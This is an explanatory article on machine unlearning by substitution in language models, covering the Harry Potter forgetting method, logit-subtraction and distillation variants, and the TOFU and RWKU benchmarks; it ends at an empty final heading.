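# Machine unlearning by substitution: training language models toward generic or counterfactual answers

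## What does it mean to make a model forget by teaching it something else?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Developers want this because European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased, authors have sued over the use of their books, and some technical knowledge could help people build weapons. One method is to lower the probability of the unwanted text. Another is substitution, which trains the model to give a different answer in place of the original. In the best-documented case, from October 2023, Microsoft researchers Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich released a version of Meta's Llama-2 chat model that they had trained to forget the Harry Potter books.

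A language model predicts the next token in a text, where tokens are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for how well it would fit next. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller body of text. At each position in the text, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with a target token and adjusts the parameters to make the target more likely. Substitution depends on the fact that the target can differ from the token that actually comes next in the text.

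The forget set is the texts or question-answer pairs whose influence must be removed, and the retain set is the data whose knowledge the model must keep. A fresh model trained without the forget set is called the retain model and serves as a reference for real ignorance. By the standard definitions, which Yoon, Jun and No (2026) give in *Position*, unlearning is exact if its results follow the same probability distribution as the results of retraining on the retain set alone. It is approximate if the two distributions are within a set tolerance of each other, under a stated measure of distance between parameters or between behaviours. Exact unlearning is rarely feasible for large models. Eldan and Russinovich (2023) note in *Who's Harry Potter?* that pretraining Llama-2-7B took over 184,000 GPU-hours, while their approximate method took about one. Often nobody can even build the retain model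 for comparison because, as Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, outside auditors have no access to proprietary training data.

### Suppression, refusal and substitution

Suppose a model correctly places Stephen King's birth in Portland, Maine, and has to forget that fact. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts unlearning methods by what they train the model to do. Suppression takes a text *x* that contains the fact and minimises log *p*(*x*), so that the model produces such text less often. Refusal pairs the question *q* with a polite non-answer *r* and minimises −log *p*(*r* | *q*), which makes the non-answer more likely. Substitution has the same form as refusal but replaces *r* with an alternative answer.

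| Approach | What the training does | Where was Stephen King born? |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | "Portland, Maine" |
| Suppression | Lowers the probability of the old answer | Unpredictable: another town, or broken text |
| Refusal | Raises the probability of declining | "I don't know." |
| Substitution, generic | Raises the probability of what an ignorant model would write | "In a small town" |
| Substitution, counterfactual | Raises the probability of an invented answer | "Beijing" |

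Ye and colleagues list a drawback of each older approach. Suppression doesn't control what the model outputs instead, and refusal can spread to questions unrelated to the target. Substitution seems to avoid both problems, but it has other drawbacks, including more invented answers on unrelated subjects.

The generic predictions in the table are estimates of the next token that the retain model, which never saw the forget set, would produce. The counterfactual answers are specific, plausible and false, and they need not resemble anything the retain model would write. A model with no information about Stephen King would presumably spread its probability over many birthplaces, whereas a model fine-tuned on "Beijing" alone may give that answer with confidence. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) treats such confidence as a misinformation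 problem and addresses it by training on several sampled alternatives for each question.

The difference is harder to see in a finished model. Eldan and Russinovich trained their model on generic predictions, yet it described Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director" when asked who he is, and it completed a sentence about his two best friends with a talking cat and a dragon. *Who's Harry Potter?*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, attributes this to Llama-2's own tendency to invent answers about unfamiliar names rather than admit ignorance. That may well be right, but checking it would require a retain model, which Eldan and Russinovich didn't have.

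Some researchers would not call any of this unlearning. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word for methods that aim at equivalence with retraining. They classify the Harry Potter work as knowledge editing, because it overwrites behaviour without removing the influence of the data. They give the example of a model that has learned from unauthorised worked solutions in mathematics. Training could stop it from answering those questions but leave intact the general skill it learned from them. Qiu and colleagues make a similar distinction: editing starts from a chosen new state of knowledge, while unlearning need not replace what it removes. The objection is persuasive against counterfactual answers, but it seems to me too strongly worded for generic predictions, whose stated target is the retain model's output, even if the method only approximates it.

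### Why Eldan and Russinovich wanted a replacement

The obvious way to make a model unlearn a book is to train on the book with the sign of the loss reversed, which penalizes the model for predicting the next word correctly. Eldan and Russinovich report that this did not give promising results on Harry Potter, and they use two example sentences to explain why. In the first, Harry goes up to someone and says, "Hello. My name is", and the next word is "Harry". Anyone who reads English could guess it, because the name appears at the start of the sentence. Penalizing this prediction damages the model's grasp of the phrase "my name is" and does little to its knowledge of the novels. Most tokens in a novel can likewise be predicted by knowing the language, without knowing the plot.

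The other sentence begins "Harry Potter's two best friends are". The original model assigns almost all of the probability for the next word to "Ron" and "Hermione". Penalising "Ron" works slowly, and once it works, "Hermione" becomes the most likely next word.

When training pushes down log *p*(Ron) in a softmax, the push on Ron's own logit is proportional to 1 − *p*(Ron), so at a probability of 99% it is a hundredth of its maximum strength. Every other token's logit rises in proportion to the probability it already has, so the second most likely token gains most. The procedure doesn't favour words from outside the books. Eldan and Russinovich therefore wanted to give the model a plausible alternative to "Ron" as an explicit target. They built such targets by combining the predictions of a further-trained copy of the model with a dictionary of replacement names.

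Eldan and Russinovich argue from examples, but later experiments found the failure they predict. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, trained Llama-2-7B to forget a fictional author, Raven Marais, using a penalty on the forget set and a second term to keep other predictions steady. After two passes through the data, the model answered a question about Marais's career with half a sentence and then repeated the word "running" over and over. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* attributes this kind of nonsense to training without a positive signal about what to say instead. These results don't prove that suppression must fail, and Eldan and Russinovich acknowledge that reversed training had worked in some privacy settings.

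Researchers had already used false targets on image classifiers. In *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (2020), Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh gave random wrong labels to the images to be forgotten and briefly retrained the model. They used handwritten digits and CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. In *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?* (2023), Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues replaced the random labels with the outputs of an "incompetent teacher", an untrained network with random parameters. The model learns to match this teacher's output probabilities on the images to be forgotten and the original network's probabilities on everything else.

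Chundawat and colleagues also noted that a wrong answer can reveal that a model has been made to forget something, which they named the Streisand effect. A classifier that has never seen a Boeing should still label one an aeroplane, so a classifier that labels every Boeing a mushroom must still be recognising Boeings. How a model treats a class it has never seen varies from case to case. In their measurements, a network retrained without pictures of babies still put 82% of them in the broader class of people, while one retrained without rockets put only 3% of rockets among vehicles. Their method came close to both figures, at 77% and 2%.

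Later work suggests that the incompetent teacher can leave much of a model's knowledge recoverable even when the model passes tests of its outputs. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tested the method on ten classes, eight of which had fallen to 0% accuracy, and an existing relearning attack restored all ten to between 70% and 98%. *RULER* (2026), which adapted the method to tabular data, found that it passed output tests. Language adds a further difficulty because a randomly chosen word usually ruins the sentence, whereas a randomly chosen label in a classifier is still a valid label.

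### Two test beds: TOFU and RWKU

Much of the evidence on substitution comes from two benchmarks. TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write the biographies from preset attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' occupations. An earlier attempt without presets produced many authors born around 1975 and many book titles containing "echoes" or "whispers". Because the authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only through fine-tuning on the benchmark. Experimenters can therefore obtain a retain model with little compute by fine-tuning a second copy without the forget set.

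The forget set covers 1%, 5% or 10% of the invented authors, which means 2, 10 or 20 people and 40, 200 or 400 questions. A separate score, Model Utility, combines results on the remaining invented authors, on real authors and on general facts. It is a harmonic mean, so one very low result greatly lowers the whole score.

To measure forgetting, Maini and colleagues start from a quantity called the Truth Ratio. One of their questions asks what genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The true answer is historical fiction, and GPT-4 supplies a paraphrase of it, *ã*, along with five false variants in the same wording, such as "Romance". The Truth Ratio is

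$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average of } P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|} \text{ over the false answers } \hat a}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

where the exponents correct for the length of each answer. If the false answers average 0.2 and the true one scores 0.8, the ratio is 0.25 and the model clearly favours the truth. The paraphrase matters because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the exact original wording. The ratio can therefore expose a model that no longer recites the answer but still leans towards it.

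To measure Forget Quality, the tester computes the Truth Ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retain model. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then finds the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. Forget Quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high value means that the test does not distinguish the unlearned model from the retain model. For a model trained on all 200 authors, before any unlearning, the value on the 10% split was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) counts anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, a threshold that can also be used to judge results in later papers.

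Forget Quality is a p-value, so failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, especially in a small sample. With the 40 questions in the 1% split, the two curves must lie roughly 0.30 apart before the test rejects at the 0.05 level. With the 400 in the 10% split, a gap of about 0.10 is enough, so the 1% split is much easier to pass. Even so, none of the four baseline methods that Maini and colleagues tried in January 2024 scored above 0.05 on the 1% split. TOFU has remained in heavy use since. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed" of the field, and *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) applies Forget Quality to a series of deletion requests, scoring them together at the end to catch earlier deletions that resurface.

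The Real-World Knowledge Unlearning benchmark, *RWKU*, uses real people as its unlearning targets. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) started from a public ranking of famous people and kept the 200 whose Wikipedia pages drew the most views, including Stephen King. They give each unlearning method the target's name and the original model but no forget or retain texts, reasoning that nobody could find every passage about a celebrity in a pretraining corpus. The original model can write texts about the person to serve as a forget set.

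The benchmark then puts 13,131 probes to the unlearned model. Some are fill-in-the-blank sentences or plain questions, but more than half are adversarial prompts designed to elicit the old answer, for instance through role play or a reversed question. Another 11,379 probes test neighbouring knowledge, meaning facts about people and things linked from the target's Wikipedia page. For the forgetting test, Jin and colleagues kept only questions that Llama 3 8B could already answer, so a wrong answer after unlearning reflects a real change.

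TOFU has a retain model, but its facts entered the model through a few rounds of fine-tuning on tidy question-answer pairs, which poorly imitates how models absorb knowledge from thousands of web pages. Maini and colleagues defend this choice, arguing that the people likely to invoke a right to be forgotten are private individuals who appear in a document or two, and that it is unclear what forgetting a former president would mean. RWKU tests realistic knowledge but has no retain model, since nobody has trained Llama 3 without text about Stephen King. Yoon and colleagues therefore interpret its scores as measuring how robustly a method suppresses knowledge. A model that gives King's birthplace as Beijing can earn the same score on RWKU's forget probes as one never trained on text about him.

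## How can a model trained further on a text show what an ignorant model would say?

Eldan and Russinovich had no retain model to supply generic predictions, but they could easily train Llama-2 further on the books to make a model that knew them better. They called this the reinforced model. If further training on the books raises a token's logit, the token probably depends on knowledge of the books, and an ignorant model would give it less weight.

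The training text consisted of the Harry Potter novels (about 2.1 million tokens) and another million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopaedia-style entries about them. After three passes through this text, the reinforced model tended to bring up Harry Potter even when the prompt didn't refer to it. It continued "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione, and "The scar on his" with "forehead".

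### Subtracting what the extra training added

At every position in the text, the baseline (the original model) and the reinforced model each give a logit to every token in the vocabulary. Eldan and Russinovich first define the generic logits as

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

The difference in brackets is the change that reinforcement made. Subtracting it moves the baseline's logits in the opposite direction, and the positive number α sets how far. The version they actually used has one addition:

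$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The formula therefore lowers only the logits that rose and leaves the rest unchanged. With α = 5, the value in the Harry Potter experiment, a token's logit drops five points for every point it gained. The token with the highest resulting logit becomes the training label.

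Take the sentence "Harry Potter went back to class where he saw". The table below uses invented logits and α = 5.

| Next token | Baseline | Reinforced | Change | Generic, with ReLU | Generic, without ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 10 | 11 | +1 | 5 | 5 |
| Hermione | 9.5 | 10.8 | +1.3 | 3 | 3 |
| the | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| her | 6 | 5.8 | −0.2 | 6 | 7 |

If these four tokens were the whole vocabulary, the baseline would give "Ron" a probability of 60% and "Hermione" 36%. The generic logits reduce these to 9% and 1% and give "the" 66% and "her" 24%, so "the" becomes the label.

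The last column shows what happens without the ReLU. "Her" gains a point because reinforcement happened to lower it, and it ties with "the". An unsuitable token that started at 4 and fell to 3.2 would end at 8 and become the label. Eldan and Russinovich reasoned that the useful information lies in the logits that went up, but they report only that the ReLU seemed to give better results.

They describe the generic candidates as tokens whose probabilities did not increase, but the formula compares logits, which can give a different result. In the table, Ron's logit rises by a point while its probability falls from 60% to 54%, because Hermione's logit rises more. "Ron" would have counted as generic if the formula had compared probabilities. But comparing logits also has a weakness. Adding the same number to all the reinforced logits leaves every probability unchanged but changes the ReLU's output.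 If the reinforced logits had all been 1.3 lower, the model would have made identical predictions, but no logit would have increased, so the formula would have kept "Ron" as the label.

### Where the subtraction fails

In the example, "Ron" loses first place only if its logit rises by more than 0.6, since 10 − 5 × 0.6 = 7. In general, the rise must exceed the token's lead over the highest-scoring unaffected token, divided by α. Eldan and Russinovich describe two situations in which the logit doesn't rise enough.

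In one of them, Harry has just left Dumbledore's office and is on his way to find somebody. The baseline might rank "Ron" first and "Hermione" second, while the reinforced model ranks them the other way round because it has learned the plot in more detail. Suppose that reinforcement raises Hermione's score from 9.5 to 10.8, as before, but leaves Ron's at 10. The formula lowers Hermione's score to 3 and doesn't change Ron's, so Ron's probability rises from 60% to 94% as Hermione's falls to almost nothing. Fine-tuning then uses "Ron" as the label, which strengthens the association it was meant to remove.

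The other failure occurs when the baseline is already almost certain. Suppose "Ron" has a logit of 18 and "the" has 7. To overcome that 11-point lead, reinforcement would have to raise the logit of "Ron" by more than 2.2, but training barely moves the logit of a word whose probability is already close to one. The more certain the baseline is, the larger the required rise and the smaller the rise from training. A larger α would lower the threshold, but it would also magnify accidental changes. At α = 50, a chance rise of 0.1 would lower a harmless word's logit by five points.

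The names of the main characters are often in this position once a prompt has mentioned one of them. The formula alone had no effect on prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are", so Eldan and Russinovich combined it with predictions made after swapping the names for ordinary ones.

Even a successful subtraction only reorders the baseline's own candidates. In the example, "the" ranks first because it was the highest candidate left after the two names dropped out. The retain model might well have ranked an ordinary name such as Sarah above "the", but the baseline is unlikely to rank Sarah highly in a sentence about Harry Potter.

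### The same arithmetic while the model is writing

Researchers had subtracted one model's logits from another's before anyone applied the idea to unlearning. *DExperts* (2021) steers a language model away from, for example, toxic text with the help of two others: an "expert" that models text with the desired attribute and an "anti-expert" that models text with the undesired one. If *z* stands for the main model's logits, the next token comes from

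$$\text{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\big)$$

where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the logits of the expert and the anti-expert. If the baseline serves as its own expert and the reinforced model as the anti-expert, this becomes the formula without the ReLU. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, compared a large model with a small one, OPT-13B with OPT-125M, in order to get better prose out of the large one. They favoured text that the large model found much more likely than the small one did, and added a constraint to keep the output plausible. Like the ReLU, the constraint guards against a token winning merely because the other model dislikes it.

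Both methods work during decoding, when a finished model picks one token after another, and neither changes the model's weights. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same plan for unlearning. It trains a small assistant model to predict the forget set and nothing else, then subtracts the assistant's logits, multiplied by α, from the original model's during decoding. After "Aristotle was a famous", an ideal assistant would give every token the same logit, so the subtraction would leave the original model's probabilities unchanged. After "Isaac Newton was a famous", with Newton in the forget set, the assistant strongly favours "physicist", so the subtraction makes that word less likely.

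The assistant takes little compute to train because it reuses the first 8 of Llama-2's 32 layers, and training adjusts only about 20 million added parameters. Its training data must be chosen more carefully. When Ji and colleagues left out paraphrases of the forget set, the method failed on the 10% split of TOFU, with a Forget Quality of 10⁻⁹. With paraphrases it scored 0.52, well above the 0.05 threshold. They also trained the assistant to give flat predictions on deliberately false versions of the answers. Without this step, Model Utility fell from 0.62 to 0.55, and the answers to forgotten questions overlapped much less with the reference answers than a retain model's do.

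TOFU's Truth Ratio also compares paraphrases with false variants, so the good scores may partly reflect this resemblance between the training data and the test. Competing methods got worse when given the same extra data, so the data alone can't explain the result. But this comparison doesn't show how the assistant would do on a different form of test.

They also tried the method on Harry Potter, using a Mistral-7B model that they had first trained on passages from the books. Given the start of a passage, the unlearned model reproduced less of the original wording than Mistral had before that extra training. This test measures copying, so a model that passes it may still be able to describe the plot. Average accuracy on six general benchmarks fell only from 66.9% to 66.8%.

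The outputs can also be very different from those of an ignorant model. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the method targets Newton's biography, and after ten passes of training the combined model generates the claim that Newton was a fictional character. A model trained on nothing about Newton would have no basis for that claim. Subtraction penalises the true answer, and after enough training it can favour an outright denial.

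Because the original weights don't change, anyone who obtains them can leave out the subtraction and recover everything. The assistant is also a risk, because it compactly stores the material the developer wanted to delete. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, raise this objection to auxiliary models in general. The objection is weaker for a reinforced model, which the developer can delete after making the labels.

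### Training on the whole distribution

Eldan and Russinovich do change the weights, but they keep only the top token from the generic logits. In the worked example, fine-tuning would push the model towards "the" and discard the information that "her" was also acceptable. *RKLD* (Wang, Zi and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula, including the ReLU, with α set to 8, but takes all the resulting probabilities as the target. This is distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's output probabilities. Here the teacher combines the baseline and the reinforced model, and the student starts as a copy of the baseline.

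The teacher did badly at both forgetting and general usefulness when used directly as an unlearned model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model had already learned the forget set so thoroughly that more training on it generalised poorly, particularly to paraphrased answers. Subtracting logits on unrelated text also did damage. Distillation on the forget set avoids some of that damage because the student copies the teacher only on text where the subtraction is informative. The student also forgot better than its teacher in their tests, though it is less clear why.

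The student's success depended on how they measured the gap between the two models. The usual measure is the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence. With *t* for the teacher's probabilities and *s* for the student's, the forward and reverse versions are

$$\text{forward} = \sum_i t_i \log\frac{t_i}{s_i} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse} = \sum_i s_i \log\frac{s_i}{t_i}$$

Both divergences equal zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly. Real training stops short of that, so the choice between them matters. In the worked example, the forward divergence starts at 2.57. The two ordinary words, to which the student gives too little probability, contribute 2.78, and the two names subtract 0.21. The reverse divergence starts at 2.24, with the names contributing 2.37 and the ordinary words subtracting 0.13. A student that still favours "Ron" is therefore penalised for it mainly under the reverse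 divergence. Wang and colleagues prefer the reverse divergence for this reason, and also because they don't want the student to learn the teacher's high probabilities too closely, as these may be by-products of the softmax.

Their results on TOFU support the choice. On the 5% split, reverse divergence reached a Forget Quality of 0.79, while forward divergence with the same teacher reached about 3 × 10⁻⁵. On the 10% split, the figures were 0.52 and 10⁻⁸, though the two models' generated answers hardly differed in wording. The forward-trained model had stopped writing the true answers but still gave them an average probability of 0.26, compared with 0.04 for the reverse-trained model. A test of generated text alone would have missed this difference.

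Hina Ameen, one of TOFU's invented authors, was born in Karachi. When Wang and colleagues asked their model to complete a sentence about her birthplace, its five most likely answers were Lahore, Islamabad, Multan, Faisalabad and Abbottabad. They count this as a success because Karachi is absent. But all five cities are in Pakistan, and a model guessing from her name alone could easily have included Karachi, the country's largest city. Subtraction removes a true answer even where an ignorant model would have guessed it, so its absence can itself be a clue.

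### Doing without a second model

Dong and colleagues drop the reinforced model altogether. They take the model's logits at each position in the forget set, subtract a fixed amount γ from the token that actually comes next, and train the model to match the resulting distribution. If that token had probability *p*, its new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{-\gamma}}{1 - p + p\,e^{-\gamma}}$$

and every other token grows by the same factor, 1/(1 − *p* + *p e*^−γ). The relative order of the other tokens never changes. Applied to the invented logits with γ = 5, the method takes "Ron" from 60% to 1% and "Hermione" from 36% to 89%. This is the switch between friends that Eldan and Russinovich wanted to avoid.

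Dong and colleagues intend the move to the second most likely token, which makes sense for the data they had in mind. Their first experiments used 15,000 sequences that GPT-Neo models had memorised word for word. If the secret is a phone number, the second most likely digit is wrong and reveals little, but if it is a network of facts about two best friends, the second most likely name may be part of the same secret. The method also makes ordinary words such as "is" less likely whenever they come next in the text. To limit this, Dong and colleagues tried a variant that trains only on nouns and named entities, which gave a better balance between forgetting and fluent writing.

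The fixed target makes training stable because matching a set distribution has an end point. A method that rewards ever lower probabilities for the old text has no such end point, so the developer has to halt training at the right moment. On a benchmark of BBC news articles, the model settled at a steady distance from the reference models across the learning rates and values of γ that Dong and colleagues tried, though large values of γ did more harm to the knowledge it was supposed to keep.

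Their comparison also provides an outside test of subtraction during decoding. A GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters initially scored 0.20 for reproducing memorised sequences and 0.72 on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human writing. Subtracting the logits of a model trained to memorise the sequences cut reproduction to 0.09 but lowered MAUVE to 0.33. The method of Dong and colleagues cut reproduction to 0.11 and kept MAUVE at 0.67. They were comparing a rival method with their own, on a very small model, and without the paraphrases and false answers that Ji and colleagues found necessary. Still, the result suggests that simple subtraction can make a model's text much less like human writing.

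A contrast can also come from prompts. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, run the same model under two descriptions of the writer, such as an expert in a subject and a novice in it. For a token *x* after the earlier text *h*, they define the target as

$$P_{\text{erased}}(x \mid h) \propto P(x \mid h)\left(\frac{P(x \mid \text{novice}, h)}{P(x \mid \text{expert}, h)}\right)^{\eta}$$

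By Bayes' rule, the fraction is also proportional to how much more the text so far, with *x* added, looks like a novice's writing than an expert's, so the model serves as its own classifier. Taking logarithms gives the formula from *DExperts*, with η replacing α and two prompts replacing two models. The contrast no longer depends on what further training changes. The probability of a token that the baseline predicts with near certainty can still fall, provided the novice prompt makes that token less likely.

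Gandikota and colleagues put this target into the weights by training low-rank adapters, small sets of added parameters, in the model's early layers. A second term in the loss keeps predictions on other text as they were. Smaller models also needed a third term, which trains them on passages generated with the formula. Without it, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote gibberish when asked about the erased subject.

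They tested the method on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on the biology questions fell from 64% to 30%, while its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 58.5% to 56.6%. When they replaced the novice-expert target with random values, the biology score was still 58%, which is fairly direct evidence that the contrast between novice and expert caused the drop. On the cybersecurity questions, random values lowered the score almost as much as the real target did, but they also made the model's text incoherent.

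Gandikota and colleagues also compared their method with the Harry Potter model that Eldan and Russinovich released. On four-option questions about the books, the original Llama-2 chat model scored 66%, the released model 59% and their novice-expert model 38%. Gandikota and colleagues were testing their own method, but they used the released Harry Potter model, so its score doesn't depend on how well they reimplemented Eldan and Russinovich's method.

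A novice prompt is also an imperfect stand-in for the retain model, because it produces the model's imitation of how novices write. That imitation may include stock phrases that a model without the knowledge would not produce. Asked a technical question about vaccines, one of the trained models made a vague guess and added that the subject sounded too dangerous to pursue. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that the text is sometimes incoherent and that the models also do worse on related, harmless subjects.

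| Method | Where the contrast comes from | Target | Original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DExperts* | Separate models of wanted and unwanted text | Whole distribution | Unchanged |
| Li and colleagues | A large model and a small one | Plausible tokens, scored by contrast | Unchanged |
| Eldan and Russinovich | The model before and after further training | One token | Fine-tuned |
| Ji and colleagues | A small assistant trained on the forget set | Whole distribution | Unchanged |
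| Wang and colleagues | The model before and after further training | Whole distribution | Fine-tuned |
| Dong and colleagues | The actual next token in the text | Whole distribution | Fine-tuned |
| Gandikota and colleagues | One model under two prompts | Whole distribution | Adapters added |

### Comparing the results

In their 2025 survey, Qiu and colleagues list two later methods, Obliviate and PerMU, that also build a target by manipulating logits. They also describe δ-unlearning, which helps when a developer can't change the large model itself. It computes the difference in logits between two small models, one of which has unlearned the data, and adds that difference to the large model's output. Ji and colleagues tested a closely related method on TOFU and found that it failed on the 5% and 10% splits with all three unlearning objectives they tried. They attribute the failures to the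 objectives, which were the usual penalties and preference losses.

The successful methods are harder to rank against one another. On the 5% and 10% splits of TOFU, Ji and colleagues report Forget Quality of 0.73 and 0.48, and Wang and colleagues report 0.79 and 0.52, which is no real difference. On the 5% split, they report Model Utility of 0.62 and 0.56 respectively. This 0.06 gap means little, because both groups also tested a competing method, Negative Preference Optimization, on that split with the same learning rate and batch size, and one measured its utility at 0.19 and the other at 0.34.

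Both groups also reported each method at the training epoch where its Forget Quality peaked, which can only be found with a retain model. The scores therefore show how good the predictions can be when a retain model is available for comparison. A developer without one has to choose α, γ or η, and decide when to stop training, by some other means. Eldan and Russinovich tried using GPT-4 to judge the completions, found it inaccurate, and read the final model's answers themselves.

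## How does swapping names and invented terms make training targets?

The subtraction has almost no effect on prompts that already name a main character, so Eldan and Russinovich change the names in these prompts. They replace "Harry Potter" with an ordinary name, let the baseline predict the next word, and train the model to give the same prediction after the original sentence. The baseline is likely to complete "Harry Potter studies" with "magic", "wizardry" or "at the Hogwarts school". With an ordinary name, its predictions should move towards "art", "the sciences" or "at the local elementary school", which is roughly what a model with no knowledge of the books would write.

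### The dictionary of anchored terms

Changing one name is rarely enough, because other terms on the page, such as Hogwarts and Quidditch, make the book easy to recognize. Eldan and Russinovich therefore gave GPT-4 random passages and asked it to list the names and expressions peculiar to the series, which they call anchored terms. They also asked it to suggest a replacement for each term that would fit the sentence but not be unique to the books. Each call returned a small dictionary, and together the dictionaries covered about 1,500 terms.

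| Anchored term | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Harry | Jon |
| Ron | Tom |
| Hogwarts | Mystic Academy |
| Quidditch | Skyball |
| Apparition | Teleportation |
| house-elves | magic servants |
| Felix Felicis | Fortune Elixir |

Many of the replacements are less ordinary than the plan seems to require. Jon playing Skyball at Mystic Academy is still a boy at a school of magic, so a model trained on the novels many times might well recognise the story. Its predictions on the translated text could still draw on the books.

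*Decouple to Forget* (2026) checks replacements more strictly than earlier work, using a second prompt to reject any that contain the original or a near-paraphrase, change the type of thing named, or add new facts. The Harry Potter dictionary also replaces an oath about being up to no good with a promise to cause mischief, which this check would probably reject as a near-paraphrase. It might reject "magic servants" too.

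Eldan and Russinovich also acknowledge that GPT-4 probably drew on its own knowledge of Harry Potter when it compiled the dictionary. It would lack such knowledge of text such as a private archive. They report that GPT-4 could still extract terms from unfamiliar text in preliminary experiments. They also suggest that counting unusual word sequences might work, but they didn't test this thoroughly.

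### Breaking links between names

Eldan and Russinovich want to weaken the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic" or "Hogwarts", so the training inputs have to contain the real names while the model learns to continue with something else. A simpler method would be to give "Harry" the embedding of "Jon", where an embedding is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a token. They reject this method because the story would survive under other names, and a user could switch the same names in the prompt and translate the answer back.

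The input keeps its original wording, and the labels are the model's predictions on the translated text. In a sample block from the paper, where Hermione is clutching at Ron, the label for "Ron" is "her". The label for the first piece of "Ravenclaw" is "the", and where the characters direct their wands somewhere, the label for "wands" is "gaze". The label for "Harry" is "Jack" because the model predicted that name, even though the dictionary replaces "Harry" with "Jon". When the model is trained to predict "Jack", it has already processed "Hermione" and "Ron" in the same passage. Fine-tuning therefore teaches it to stop drawing on the books in the contexts that used to prompt it to do so.

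### Lining up the two texts

The two versions of a passage usually differ in length, so the procedure has to record which positions correspond. For example, suppose each word is one token and "At Hogwarts Harry played" is translated as "At Mystic Academy Jon played". "Hogwarts", the second original token, corresponds to "Academy", the third translated token, because the baseline hasn't processed the whole replacement until then. "Played" is fourth in the original and fifth in the translation, so the baseline's prediction after the fifth translated token is the label for the token that follows the fourth original token.

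Tokenisation complicates the substitution. Llama-2's tokeniser encodes "Harry" differently depending on whether a space comes before it, so the search for anchored terms must cover both encodings. Many names also consist of several tokens, and the original method doesn't train on the tokens inside a name.

With the positions aligned, Eldan and Russinovich apply the subtraction. In their pseudocode, the baseline's logits on the translated text take the place of its logits on the original:

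$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{translated}} - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{translated}})$$

The reinforced model still processes the original text. The difference in brackets now reflects the real names as well as the extra training, which helps with prompts on which the baseline was too certain. Suppose that "Ron" has a logit of 18 in the baseline and 18.1 in the reinforced model, while "the" has 7 in both. With α = 5, the plain subtraction lowers "Ron" only to 17.5. Suppose also that on the translated text the baseline gives "Ron" 8 and "the" 7, because it still partly recognises the story. Using the translated text alone would still make "Ron" the label. The combined formula lowers "Ron" from 8 by 5 × 10.1, to −42.5, so "the" becomes the label.

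### When Harry says his name is Jon

The translation can produce training targets that contradict the original text. In the sentence "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", the dictionary changes the first "Harry" to "Jon", so the baseline model predicts that Jon will introduce himself as Jon. But the fine-tuning input still begins with "Harry", so the model would learn that someone called Harry says his name is Jon. Eldan and Russinovich found that such labels made the model's completions inconsistent.

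They made two corrections. First, once an anchored term had appeared in a block, they left its later appearances in that block out of the loss, so the second "Harry" in the example had no effect on training. Second, they lowered the logits of replacements whose originals had already appeared. Suppose the passage continues "Ron looked up when", and the baseline's best guess on the translated text is "Jon". That label would introduce a new character. With the logit for "Jon" lowered, a word such as "he" can become the label instead.

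The first correction discards a good deal of training signal, because each block trains the model on Harry's name at most once, even in a novel that mentions him on every page. Both corrections apply only within a single block, so Harry can be Jack in one passage and somebody else in the next. Ye and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on counterfactual training, list the Harry Potter method among those whose substitutes start to contradict one another as the number of samples grows.

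*The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) avoids contradictions by using fixed tables, though it uses the altered texts to test models, not to train them to forget. One set of tables lists five invented substitutes for every name in a subject. The first version of a text uses the first substitute for every name, the second uses the second, and so on, so each version describes a consistent fictional world. A table can still miss passages it should change. In the Harry Potter data, 11 of the 96 pairs of texts contained no name from the table, so they stayed unchanged. For passages like these, Eldan and Russinovich's method would depend entirely on the reinforced model.

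### Settings and reported results

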